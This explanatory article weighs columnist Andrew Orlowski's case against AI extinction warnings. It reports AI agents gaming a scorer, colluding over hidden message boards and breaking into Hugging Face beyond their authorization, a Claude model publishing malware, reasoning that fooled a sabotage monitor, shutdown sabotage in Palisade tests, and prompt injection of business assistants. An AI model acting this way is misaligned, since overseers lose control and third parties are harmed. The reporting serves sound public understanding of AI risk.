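# Telegraph columnist Andrew Orlowski's case against AI extinction warnings

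## Who is Andrew Orlowski, and which warnings was he answering?

Andrew Orlowski is a British technology journalist who writes a weekly column for The Daily Telegraph. He argues that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are science fiction, and that a credulous elite has taken them up. He says AI can neither plan nor spread, and he compares the fear of it to a cult. The warnings he was answering date from the spring of 2023. An open letter asked for a pause in AI development, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known scientists, left Google and spoke about the danger.

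The warnings were about existential risk, which is researchers' term for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They were prompted by large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can write, answer questions and produce code. A language model can also drive an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them.

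Most people who worry about extinction fear what later AI systems might do, rather than chatbots. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a system autonomous enough to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. In the worst case, AI improves AI faster than people can understand or contain the process, until its makers can no longer control the resulting systems. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend and joined the company's board in September 2026, said publicly that he shares the fear of rapid self-improvement.

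### Career and the House of Lords inquiry

Before becoming a journalist, Orlowski was a programmer who worked on "mission critical systems", according to *About Andrew*, the biographical page of his website (Orlowski, 2025). In the 1990s he started an investigative magazine in Manchester and wrote for Private Eye. He then spent 19 years at The Register, a technology news site, including seven in San Francisco, and was one of its senior editors when he left in 2019. He began writing for the Telegraph that autumn and became a regular business columnist there in March 2021.

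For most of that time he has been concerned with techno-utopianism, the belief that technology will by itself deliver a better society. Harvard Law School invited him to a panel on it in 2004. In The New York Times in 2010, he compared the singularity, a predicted merger of people and machines into a new superintelligence, to rich people building themselves a lifeboat. His research on what he calls techno-utopian cults contributed to *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, Adam Curtis's 2011 BBC documentary series, on which he says he was associate producer. He says that in his writing he asks "why do we make machines magical" and why people insist that humans are faulty machines.

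On the same page he writes that he gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into AI and "was the only sceptical voice". The Lords set up the inquiry in June 2017, and their Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. The transcripts in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* show that he was wrong about this.

Orlowski appeared on 10 October 2017 with two other journalists, Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times and Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC. Cellan-Jones said he slightly echoed Orlowski, "although perhaps not in so extreme a way", and thought AI was possibly at the peak of its hype. O'Connor said companies had rebadged ordinary data analysis as AI because it sounded sexier. Viscount Ridley, one of the peers, asked how to reconcile "the extreme scepticism of you three" with the excitement of the academics who had just left the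 room. He immediately admitted that he was exaggerating, so the remark shows only that someone who was there did not see Orlowski as a lone dissenter.

The session of 19 December is harder to reconcile with the claim. David Edgerton, a historian of technology at King's College London, read out a 1963 speech in which the politician Harold Wilson warned that machines might come to control man. Edgerton told the peers that most talk of this kind was "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago". He blamed "a problem of elite understanding" rather than the press, which is close to the complaint Orlowski would later make about extinction warnings. The statistician David Spiegelhalter was "deeply suspicious" of the phrase "artificial intelligence" and remembered the claims of 30 years earlier as "utter puff", though he also called recent work in machine learning extraordinary. The headline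 of Computer Weekly's report, *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee*, reflected the mood of the day, and the article refers to "press sceptics", in the plural, at the October session.

When Orlowski testified to the committee in 2017, he was the most thorough doubter on his panel. He called himself a contrarian and urged the committee to have projects appoint a "professional naysayer". But his doubts were about productivity and jobs. He cited a paradox that the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out some 30 years before, that adult games are easy for computers while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old are extremely hard. He expected robotics to advance steadily, with no giant step, and attributed "the AI panic of today" to the threat to middle-class jobs. Extinction came up only when Cellan-Jones admitted that he had helped the hype along by interviewing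 the physicist Stephen Hawking, who, by Cellan-Jones's account, had said that AI was likely to kill everyone within 40 or 50 years. Orlowski did not take the subject up. His testimony is evidence of an early and consistent distrust of claims for AI, but it has little bearing on whether he was right about existential risk.

### The three warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first warning, the pause letter, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model. According to Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, the signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies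 did not agree. Work on existing systems could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and academic researchers would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

The signatories wanted a good deal from governments as well:

- regulators able to track advanced AI and the large data centres used to train it
- watermarks, so that people could tell when AI had produced something
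- rules on who is liable when AI causes harm
- public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption

Kahn pointed out that the letter had no definition of how "powerful" a model was and no explanation of how anyone would verify a halt.

Extinction was a fairly small part of the letter. It also gave misinformation and the automation of jobs as reasons for concern, alongside the prospect of a superintelligence that could endanger civilisation. Anthony Aguirre's retrospective for the institute a year later, *The Pause Letter* (2024), listed misinformation, mass unemployment, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, and the concentration of power, but did not name extinction. A reader could think extinction impossible and still want most of what the letter proposed, so even a good argument that AI won't cause extinction leaves much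 of the letter unanswered.

Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The companies did not pause, and Aguirre wrote that they had, if anything, sped up.

Some experts objected at once, for different reasons. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the proposal "a terrible idea" and said only government force could make it work. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the letter fed the hype it was meant to resist. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Some academics therefore shared Orlowski's skepticism of the warnings in 2023, as some had in 2017, though Bender and Narayanan objected mainly because they thought talk of superhuman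 machines distracted from harms AI was already causing.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, followed with the extinction statement at the end of May. It was one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It made no proposal, gave no date and didn't explain how extinction would happen. Hundreds of people signed. *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) names Bill Gates and the musician Grimes among them, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It became common in Silicon Valley to ask people for their "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

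People could sign so short a sentence for different reasons. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a post of 1 June 2023, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier explained why he had signed. He did not expect AI to cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, all of them dangers "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he thought it a low bar to ask that AI get as much effort as future pandemics. The headlines, which were all about extinction, surprised him. He concluded that he should have taken note of that word and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

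Schneier also quoted with approval three academics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan, who believed that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That was their impression, without a survey to support it, and Schneier is only one signatory. But his case is enough to show that the list of names is not a count of people who expected extinction. Those who cite the signatures as proof of expert alarm have to allow for readings like his, and so does a critic who treats the signatories as believers in a single doctrine.

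Hinton's warning had come at the start of the same month. He was 75, a vice president at Google and a pioneer of neural networks, the method behind modern language models. Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, says he left Google because of his age and because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. David Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than*, reports that Hinton had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to it and would go much further, and he asked, "How do we survive that?"

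Hinton started by comparing AI with the human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. The technology behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and a trillion, at most a hundredth as many, yet he estimated that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that the machine might therefore have a better way of learning than the brain does. But knowing many facts is different from acting on them, an objection that Orlowski and others would press. Hinton's second point was that copies of an AI system can share what they have learned almost instantly, which people cannot do. This is easier to check because it follows from how the software works.

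Hinton also expected governments and other bad actors to use such systems to sway elections and fight wars, and he suggested an international agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But he was more afraid of the machines themselves. Ben Lazarus, who interviewed him for The Spectator as the news broke, wrote in *The godfather of AI* (2023) that Hinton now believed AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton told him it was as if aliens had landed and people had not noticed "because they speak very good English".

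In front of the Lords in 2017, Orlowski cited Hinton in support of his own position, calling him "the father of machine learning" and reporting with approval his recent view that researchers needed to "rip it up and start again" to achieve what people had come to expect of them. By 2023 Hinton thought that the existing approach might already learn better than the brain. His change of mind does not settle the matter, but Orlowski can no longer cite him as an authority for the view that machine learning had reached its limits.

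### What he wrote, and where

A search of archived newspaper copies and the column list on Orlowski's website found no Telegraph column on the pause letter, the extinction statement or Hinton, but both sources are incomplete and he may well have written one. This account of his case against extinction warnings therefore relies chiefly on his signed essays in the online magazine spiked, most of them from 2023 to 2025. The late 2025 version of *About Andrew* lists The Critic and UnHerd as his regular outlets, while another copy lists spiked and UnHerd. The Critic lists an item called "Debunking the AI hype", in which he "explores the dark roots of AI". The Telegraph pieces listed on his site include one on why self-driving cars are "going nowhere".

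His 2024 Telegraph columns on AI show that he does worry about security. *Our most valuable secrets are being exposed to a million eyes* (Orlowski, 9 September 2024) describes how Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity used Microsoft's own demonstration site to change a company's bank details without the staff noticing. The weakness is that the AI cannot tell data from instructions. A one-line birthday greeting can contain hidden commands, and an AI assistant that reads the message may carry them out. Bargury told Orlowski that this was "not a solvable problem". Firms were giving such assistants their contracts, salaries and strategy papers, and by Zenity's count the public could operate 63 per cent of private business chatbots.

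So Orlowski does have concerns about AI. The danger he described in the Telegraph is a gullible tool that careless managers have trusted with their secrets, and he did not describe any machine with aims of its own. In an earlier column, *Microsoft's obsession with AI risks creating a security nightmare*, published on 29 April, Orlowski (2024) likewise argued that the company's enthusiasm for AI was putting basic software maintenance at risk.

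Orlowski probably also wrote a third piece, the Daily Telegraph's *Microsoft's obsession with artificial intelligence could be its downfall* (1 July 2024), but the archived copy has no byline. It attacks Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, for treating everything on the open web as free to copy, and cites a survey on early business trials of AI in which up to 42 per cent of respondents reported no payback. The headline nearly repeats the one from April. The writer also recalls getting a reader's email about music piracy 20 years earlier, when Orlowski was covering technology from San Francisco. That detail fits him well, but it would also fit other technology journalists of his generation.

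## Can language models plan, spread or resist being switched off?

Orlowski's most concrete argument against the extinction warnings came from a question in Parliament, which he described twice in spiked. His first account, *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is* (March 2023), correctly dates the question to February, but his second, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), dates it to March. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP and trained biologist, put the question on 22 February to Hugh Milward of Microsoft, Jen Gennai of Google and Adrian Joseph of BT.

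Fletcher was asking about "the long-term planning algorithms that will be smarter than us". She said that such an algorithm, given a mission, could in theory decide that the best way to achieve it was to remove all cows from the planet, or all humans. Someone had already given the committee the example of an algorithm that is set to cure climate change and identifies cows as a major cause. Fletcher asked whether people should turn these things on only if they could also turn them off, and whether anyone knew how to stop one, "short of pulling every server out of the wall in the globe". She granted that this was a very small part of the field, and described the danger as "low likelihood but high risk".

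Orlowski's second account also altered Fletcher's words. She had said that people were about to create something with an interest in surviving "that we cannot necessarily read", meaning that nobody could see how it reached its decisions. He quoted this correctly in March, but at the end of the year he replaced "read" with "[stop]" and described her imagined computer as "sentient and invincible", words she had not used. She did go on to ask whether anyone could stop it, so his change was more an exaggeration than an invention.

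Milward replied that he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, and that Microsoft was certainly not developing one. Orlowski took the witnesses' bafflement as a sign that Fletcher had invented the idea, but the phrase goes back to a hearing four weeks earlier, on 25 January, also recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). With Fletcher present, Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told the MPs that they should aim regulation at "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world".

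Orlowski cited that hearing. He reported that Cohen could think of no case in which AI had replaced people, and that Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, had said the best programs failed at problems a child could solve. Both men did say this about the AI of early 2023, but they disagreed with Orlowski about the risk. Cohen also told the committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", and Osborne, who did not expect it soon, thought "the bleak scenario is realistic". Orlowski mentioned neither remark.

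### What was true in March 2023

Orlowski made four claims in reply to Fletcher:

- No AI model in use did long-term planning, or was remotely capable of it.
- "The machine follows our instructions, not the other way around."
- A model could not copy itself from server to server as malware does, because malware is tiny and a model needs vast computing resources.
- If one did turn up uninvited, the server's operator would notice and "could always turn it off".

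Most of this accurately described the chatbots of the day. ChatGPT summarised and translated text but did not pursue projects. Cohen himself agreed about the off switch. When another MP, Stephen Metcalfe, asked whether people could just pull the plug, Cohen answered, "Today, absolutely—we wouldn't even need to."

The claim about instructions was already weak. Orlowski mentions in his essay that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had insulted the people testing it, which presumably nobody had asked it to do. Osborne had given the committee a better example, about a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. Children then kept falling in, and it emerged that the dog was pushing them. Osborne said AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". Gennai reassured Fletcher that humans set an AI's objective, choose its data and monitor it, and that she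 did not share the worry about losing control. But people had the same kinds of control over the dog, and it still pushed children into the river.

### Why a machine might avoid the off switch

The larger problem with the four claims is that the warnings were about later systems. Cohen distinguished AI that only predicts, which he did not expect to be dangerous in this way, from AI that plans. He saw a small chance that the dangerous kind would arrive within five years and some chance that it would not arrive for 60. Orlowski answered at the end of 2023 that such AI "doesn't exist and may never exist". That is a reasonable objection to how much attention governments were giving it, but it does not show that such AI would be safe if someone built it.

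Orlowski also found it absurd that Fletcher's machine could spread by itself and yet not survive being disconnected from the mains. But the argument that a machine would resist being switched off starts from its dependence on electricity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has not been given a fear of death, but if someone switches it off on the way, the coffee does not arrive. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of that. The robot then delivers the coffee nine times out of ten if it leaves the switch alone, and every time if it disables the switch. A robot that ranks its plans purely by the chance of delivering coffee will disable the switch, unless doing so is likely to stop the delivery. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a machine cannot achieve while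 it is off. Cohen made the same point when Fletcher asked about power supplies, saying that a sufficiently advanced system would start to be concerned about electrical failure because it would threaten the system's goals.

The argument holds only if the machine can plan, recognise that it could be shut down, and act to prevent it. A 2023 chatbot barely met the first condition. The machine's goal must also give it no reason to respect the off switch. Russell's proposed remedy addresses this last condition by making the machine uncertain about what people want. If a robot sees a 60 per cent chance that its errand is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it does 10 points of harm, going ahead regardless is worth 2 points on average. Leaving the owner free to stop it is worth 6, because the owner will allow the good errands and block the bad ones. The robot therefore has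 a reason to keep the switch working, as long as it expects the owner to judge better than it can.

Geoffrey Hinton had a different objection, that a person has to press the switch and AI systems would be able to talk them out of it. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reports that he made this forecast on the television programme 60 Minutes in October 2023. He said the systems would be very convincing because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from "all the books by Machiavelli", but he gave no example of an AI system doing this.

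### Planning and obedience in 2026

Later evidence has weakened Orlowski's claim about planning more than his other claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit, tests AI agents on research and software engineering tasks and estimates each agent's "time horizon". An agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a time horizon of 36 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14 and a half hours in February 2026, though the figure falls to about an hour if the agent has to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

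In June METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three possible results: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR regards none of them as robust, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Even the lowest figure is over a thousand times the one for GPT-3.5, but it still represents only hours of well-defined computer work, while Fletcher was imagining plans that ran for decades.

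The following month, some of the tens of thousands of agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had discovered a way to exchange messages, that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

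Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of an oversight by the test's designers. They tried to fool the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents that were running out of time passed their notes to others with more time left. The agents had rules for pausing and vetoing actions, but did not always follow them.

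This was planning by hundreds of agents over several days, though the plan was rather foolish. Within hours the agents had worked out the answers that would have earned them full marks, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not running such a check.

Many of the agents disobeyed their instructions, which allowed them to attack only one target, by one route. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one of them wrote in its reasoning. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Far more often, agents noted that their actions were out of bounds and carried on, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on the message board when the attack took off joined in. Their training may partly explain this, since it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to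 The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Cohen had described a similar problem to the committee in 2023, saying that a dog trained with treats will do as it is told until it finds the treat cupboard.

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was one of the two models involved in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad outline does not depend on Sol's reading, since OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the break-in.

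In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security exercises. The incidents involved seven runs, each by a single agent working for about 10 to 34 hours. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used information that leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

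Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. These models are closer to Orlowski's machine that follows instructions, because someone told them to capture a hidden piece of data and they kept trying. Their actions still affected the security company. When Anthropic recreated the situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time.

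### Copying and the off switch

Orlowski's claim that a model cannot copy itself has held up better. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, which tests the steps a model would have to manage: getting money and computing power, copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the models struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running, and the institute concluded that none of the five, all now old, was a credible threat.

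The 2026 break-ins do little to change this. The agents spread their access, along with commands and files, from one part of Hugging Face's systems to another, but they did not set up new copies of the model there. Size is still a weaker protection than Orlowski supposed, because an agent can do damage on a distant server without copying the model to it.

He was also too confident about the operator. The warning signs were visible, as he had said they would be, but the people at OpenAI who saw them did not grasp what they meant. The Next Web reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of tests, wiped the agents' message board and approved a restart on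 7 July. By the end of the next day the agents had built another board.

Hugging Face succeeded in shutting the agents out on 13 July. Some of those still running responded tamely. One decided to wait in case the service was overloaded, and another told the rest that a stolen credential no longer worked. But METR notes that agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems until OpenAI spotted the activity on 19 July and halted the tests. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Earlier, some agents had volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one of them reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." This looks nothing like a survival instinct, and one would expect it from Russell's argument, since an agent with no chance left of a passing score loses nothing by stopping. Ending one agent's run also did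 not end the project, because the agents shared notes.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has tested more directly whether language models resist being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), it gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when explicitly told not to interfere, and in some versions of the test the rate reached 97 per cent. The experimenters could still have closed the program by other means, but the tests show that some language models do sometimes resist being switched off.

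Less evidence supports Hinton's forecast about persuasion. The persuasion METR describes took place between agents, some of which pressed others to sacrifice their runs. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data and first sought the other agents' consent, but ethical objections stopped the plan. The closest result to Hinton's worry comes from Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards, though it involves misleading an automatic monitor rather than persuading a person not to switch a model off. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, but it found weak signs that what the model said did not always match its internal state. The model was also more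 likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

### How far this is from extinction

None of these incidents came close to killing anyone. The agents were trying to get a passing score or a hidden piece of data, and nothing they did suggests how stealing a database could lead to human extinction. METR did not investigate whether they would have done worse under other circumstances. People who fear extinction have to assume that later systems will have much greater abilities and will pursue goals that conflict with people's on a far larger scale. The events of 2026 make the second assumption more plausible, but they do not establish either one.

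Both companies had also turned off safeguards that they apply to released products, as is normal in tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The lower rates for Anthropic's newer models count against the idea that AI must behave worse as it grows more capable. But Anthropic is cautious about what those rates show, because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation.

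The hardest case to assess is the one Cohen described in 2023, of a system clever enough to raise no alarm until nobody could unplug it. The agents of July 2026, by contrast, caused an outage and left tens of thousands of messages behind, and OpenAI eventually noticed and stopped them. A system like the one Cohen described would leave much less evidence, so the fact that nobody has found one is only mildly reassuring, but it also gives no reason to think that one exists.

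## Does a tool that makes absurd mistakes pose no serious danger?

Orlowski also argues that AI makes too many stupid mistakes to be dangerous. Orlowski's *We need to calm down about artificial intelligence*, an essay in spiked from December 2022, opens with some of ChatGPT's early answers, including that Chad is the only country whose name begins and ends with the same letter and that the falcon is the fastest marine mammal. He called its output a pastiche of its training data, and wrote that it "can't understand anything at all" and was "dumber than a rock". At the time he was answering journalists who thought ChatGPT might cause mass unemployment. He applied the argument to extinction in November 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and a staff revolt had brought him back. In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, also in spiked, he put the likelihood of "a dysfunctional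 product like ChatGPT" posing an existential risk at "nil". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and a large funder of work on AI risk.)

This is hard to dispute as a statement about the ChatGPT of 2023, and most of the people Orlowski was answering could have accepted it, because they feared later systems. It counts against their warnings only if AI will go on making such mistakes and AI that makes them cannot do great harm. Orlowski doesn't defend either assumption at any length. Unreliability can itself be dangerous, as it is in a car whose brakes fail one time in ten.

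### The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon figures

Much of Orlowski's evidence of AI's unreliability is anecdotal, but he also gives figures from two universities. Writing in spiked in December 2023, he cited Stanford research as showing that GPT-4 gets 59 per cent of real clinical questions wrong, and that seven per cent of its advice is "potentially lethal". The numbers match those in Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023), a summary of preliminary results. The researchers took 64 questions that Stanford doctors had sent to an in-house service, which answers them by analysing the records of similar patients. One question was whether peak blood glucose differs between patients on ibuprofen and those on paracetamol. Twelve clinicians then compared GPT-4's answers with the service's.

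The clinicians judged that 41 per cent of GPT-4's answers agreed with the service's, and Orlowski evidently subtracted 41 from 100. But they judged only about 30 per cent to disagree, and could not tell for the other 29 per cent. The seven per cent is the share they did not consider safe. The researchers had asked them about harm to patients, not death, and the main reason for a bad mark was that GPT-4 had invented a citation.

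The full study, *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* by Dash, Thapa and colleagues, came out in April 2023, well before Orlowski's essay. It used 66 questions and counted a verdict only if more than six of the 12 physicians shared it. By that rule, GPT-4 agreed with the service on 13 questions and disagreed on 15. The physicians could not assess 3, and the other 35 had no majority verdict. None of GPT-4's answers was considered harmful by a majority.

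GPT-4 matched the known answer only a fifth of the time, but a mismatch is not necessarily an error. The service drew its answers from Stanford's patient records, which GPT-4 could not see, and it existed for cases that lacked good evidence. The physicians also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 on whether answers matched and 0.09 on whether they were harmful.

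Orlowski would have had a stronger argument if he had cited another of the preliminary results, that the models gave quite different answers when the researchers repeated a question on different days. Caution about medical AI is still sensible. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of superhuman performance rest on narrow tests, which leave out the uncertainty and incomplete information of everyday care.

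His Carnegie Mellon figure is more accurate. Orlowski (2026), in *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts*, told spiked's readers that agents such as Google's Gemini had failed 65 to 70 per cent of office tasks in "a survey by Carnegie Mellon University". It was a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built an imaginary software company with its own internal websites, wrote 175 tasks for its staff, and had a language model play the co-workers. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks, at an average of about 27 steps and $4 each. It therefore failed about 70 per cent, as Orlowski said, and most of the others did far worse. The better of two agents running on GPT-4o completed 8.6 per cent. The 65 per cent figure probably comes from press reports such as Ukrainska Pravda's *AI agents fail 70% of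 office tasks*, which combined the result with one from the software company Salesforce.

Many of the failures were as silly as any Orlowski describes. Agents got stuck because they could not close a welcome pop-up. One asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and treated the task as finished without contacting her. Another could not find the person it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. Xu and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, and they cautioned against drawing conclusions about whole jobs. Orlowski blames effective altruism for AI hype, but Open Philanthropy, which he calls the movement's biggest grant-maker, funded this record of AI's failures.

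### Twenty tries and twenty steps

How much protection a 70 per cent failure rate offers depends on whether the agent has to succeed once or every time.

If an agent has a 70 per cent chance of failing each time it tries to get into a company's network, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 per cent. It therefore has about a 99.9 per cent chance of getting in at least once. This calculation suits attacks that are easy to repeat, as long as the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. If defenders notice half of the failures and stop the agent when they do, its chance of ever getting in drops to about 46 per cent. If the agent fails because it lacks the ability to do the task, 20 attempts are no better than one. The Carnegie Mellon figure is a rate across different tasks, so it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed by trying the same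 task again.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each right 95 per cent of the time. The whole plan then works about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). This supports Orlowski's case, because taking control from humanity would presumably need a very long plan, and a plan that has to stay secret cannot survive many visible mistakes. But that figure holds only if the agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices each one and gets one more try, with the same 95 per cent chance, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 95 per cent.

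By the same arithmetic, a small gain in reliability at each step could turn a poor agent into a good one. If a single mistake ruins a 27-step task, an agent that finishes 30 per cent of such tasks gets each step right about 96 per cent of the time. If it got each step right 99 per cent of the time, it would finish 76 per cent of the tasks. Real tasks are much less uniform, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

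### A gullible assistant with access to everything

Orlowski himself made a good case that unreliable AI can be dangerous in his Daily Telegraph column of 9 September 2024, about business assistants that cannot tell data from instructions. He cited Zenity's count that the typical Fortune 500 company already ran about 3,000 of Microsoft's Copilot bots. He wrote that many attacks used to take hundreds of hours of tricking employees, but now an attacker might need only the right words. Far more people could do stupid things far more easily while exposing more private information to criminals, which he called "a lethal combination". He also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who was asked in an interview to rate AI's likely effect on business and society from nought to 10 and said it was heading for "minus six" on its current course.

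The column does not contradict the "nil" of November 2023, since emptying a company's bank account falls far short of extinction. But it means Orlowski cannot rely on a general rule that dysfunctional products are harmless. The assistants in his column are dangerous because they are easy to trick and their owners have given them access to so much.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of AI, had reached this conclusion in March 2023. Orlowski had relied on him in December 2022 for a list of things ChatGPT could not do. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus still thought language models had little to do with superintelligence, but he worried about "Mediocre AI" that was unreliable and widely deployed. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He could imagine terrorists using language models in ways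 that led to nuclear war or the release of a pathogen worse than covid. He wrote that nobody knew how likely this was, but that it was "not 0%."

Marcus signed the pause letter, but his views only partly count against Orlowski's case. The Taipei Times (2023) reported in June that he was not worried about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough, and that he thought the risks from poorly controlled AI were "maybe not literally existential". His scenarios also depend on people who want to do harm, whereas Hinton was more afraid of the machines themselves. Still, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 succeeded despite being foolish in several ways.

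### Have the mistakes gone away?

In January 2026 Orlowski wrote in spiked that GPT-5, released the previous August, could not do basic arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or read an analogue clock. His assumption that AI would stay this bad proved wrong before the year ended.

ARC Prize, which runs tests of machine reasoning, designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to measure what people can do and AI cannot. Players must work out unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them. In May, ARC Prize's report *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Its report four months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning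 between moves, the model scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer moves than AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with the extra software and 70.3 per cent without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent.

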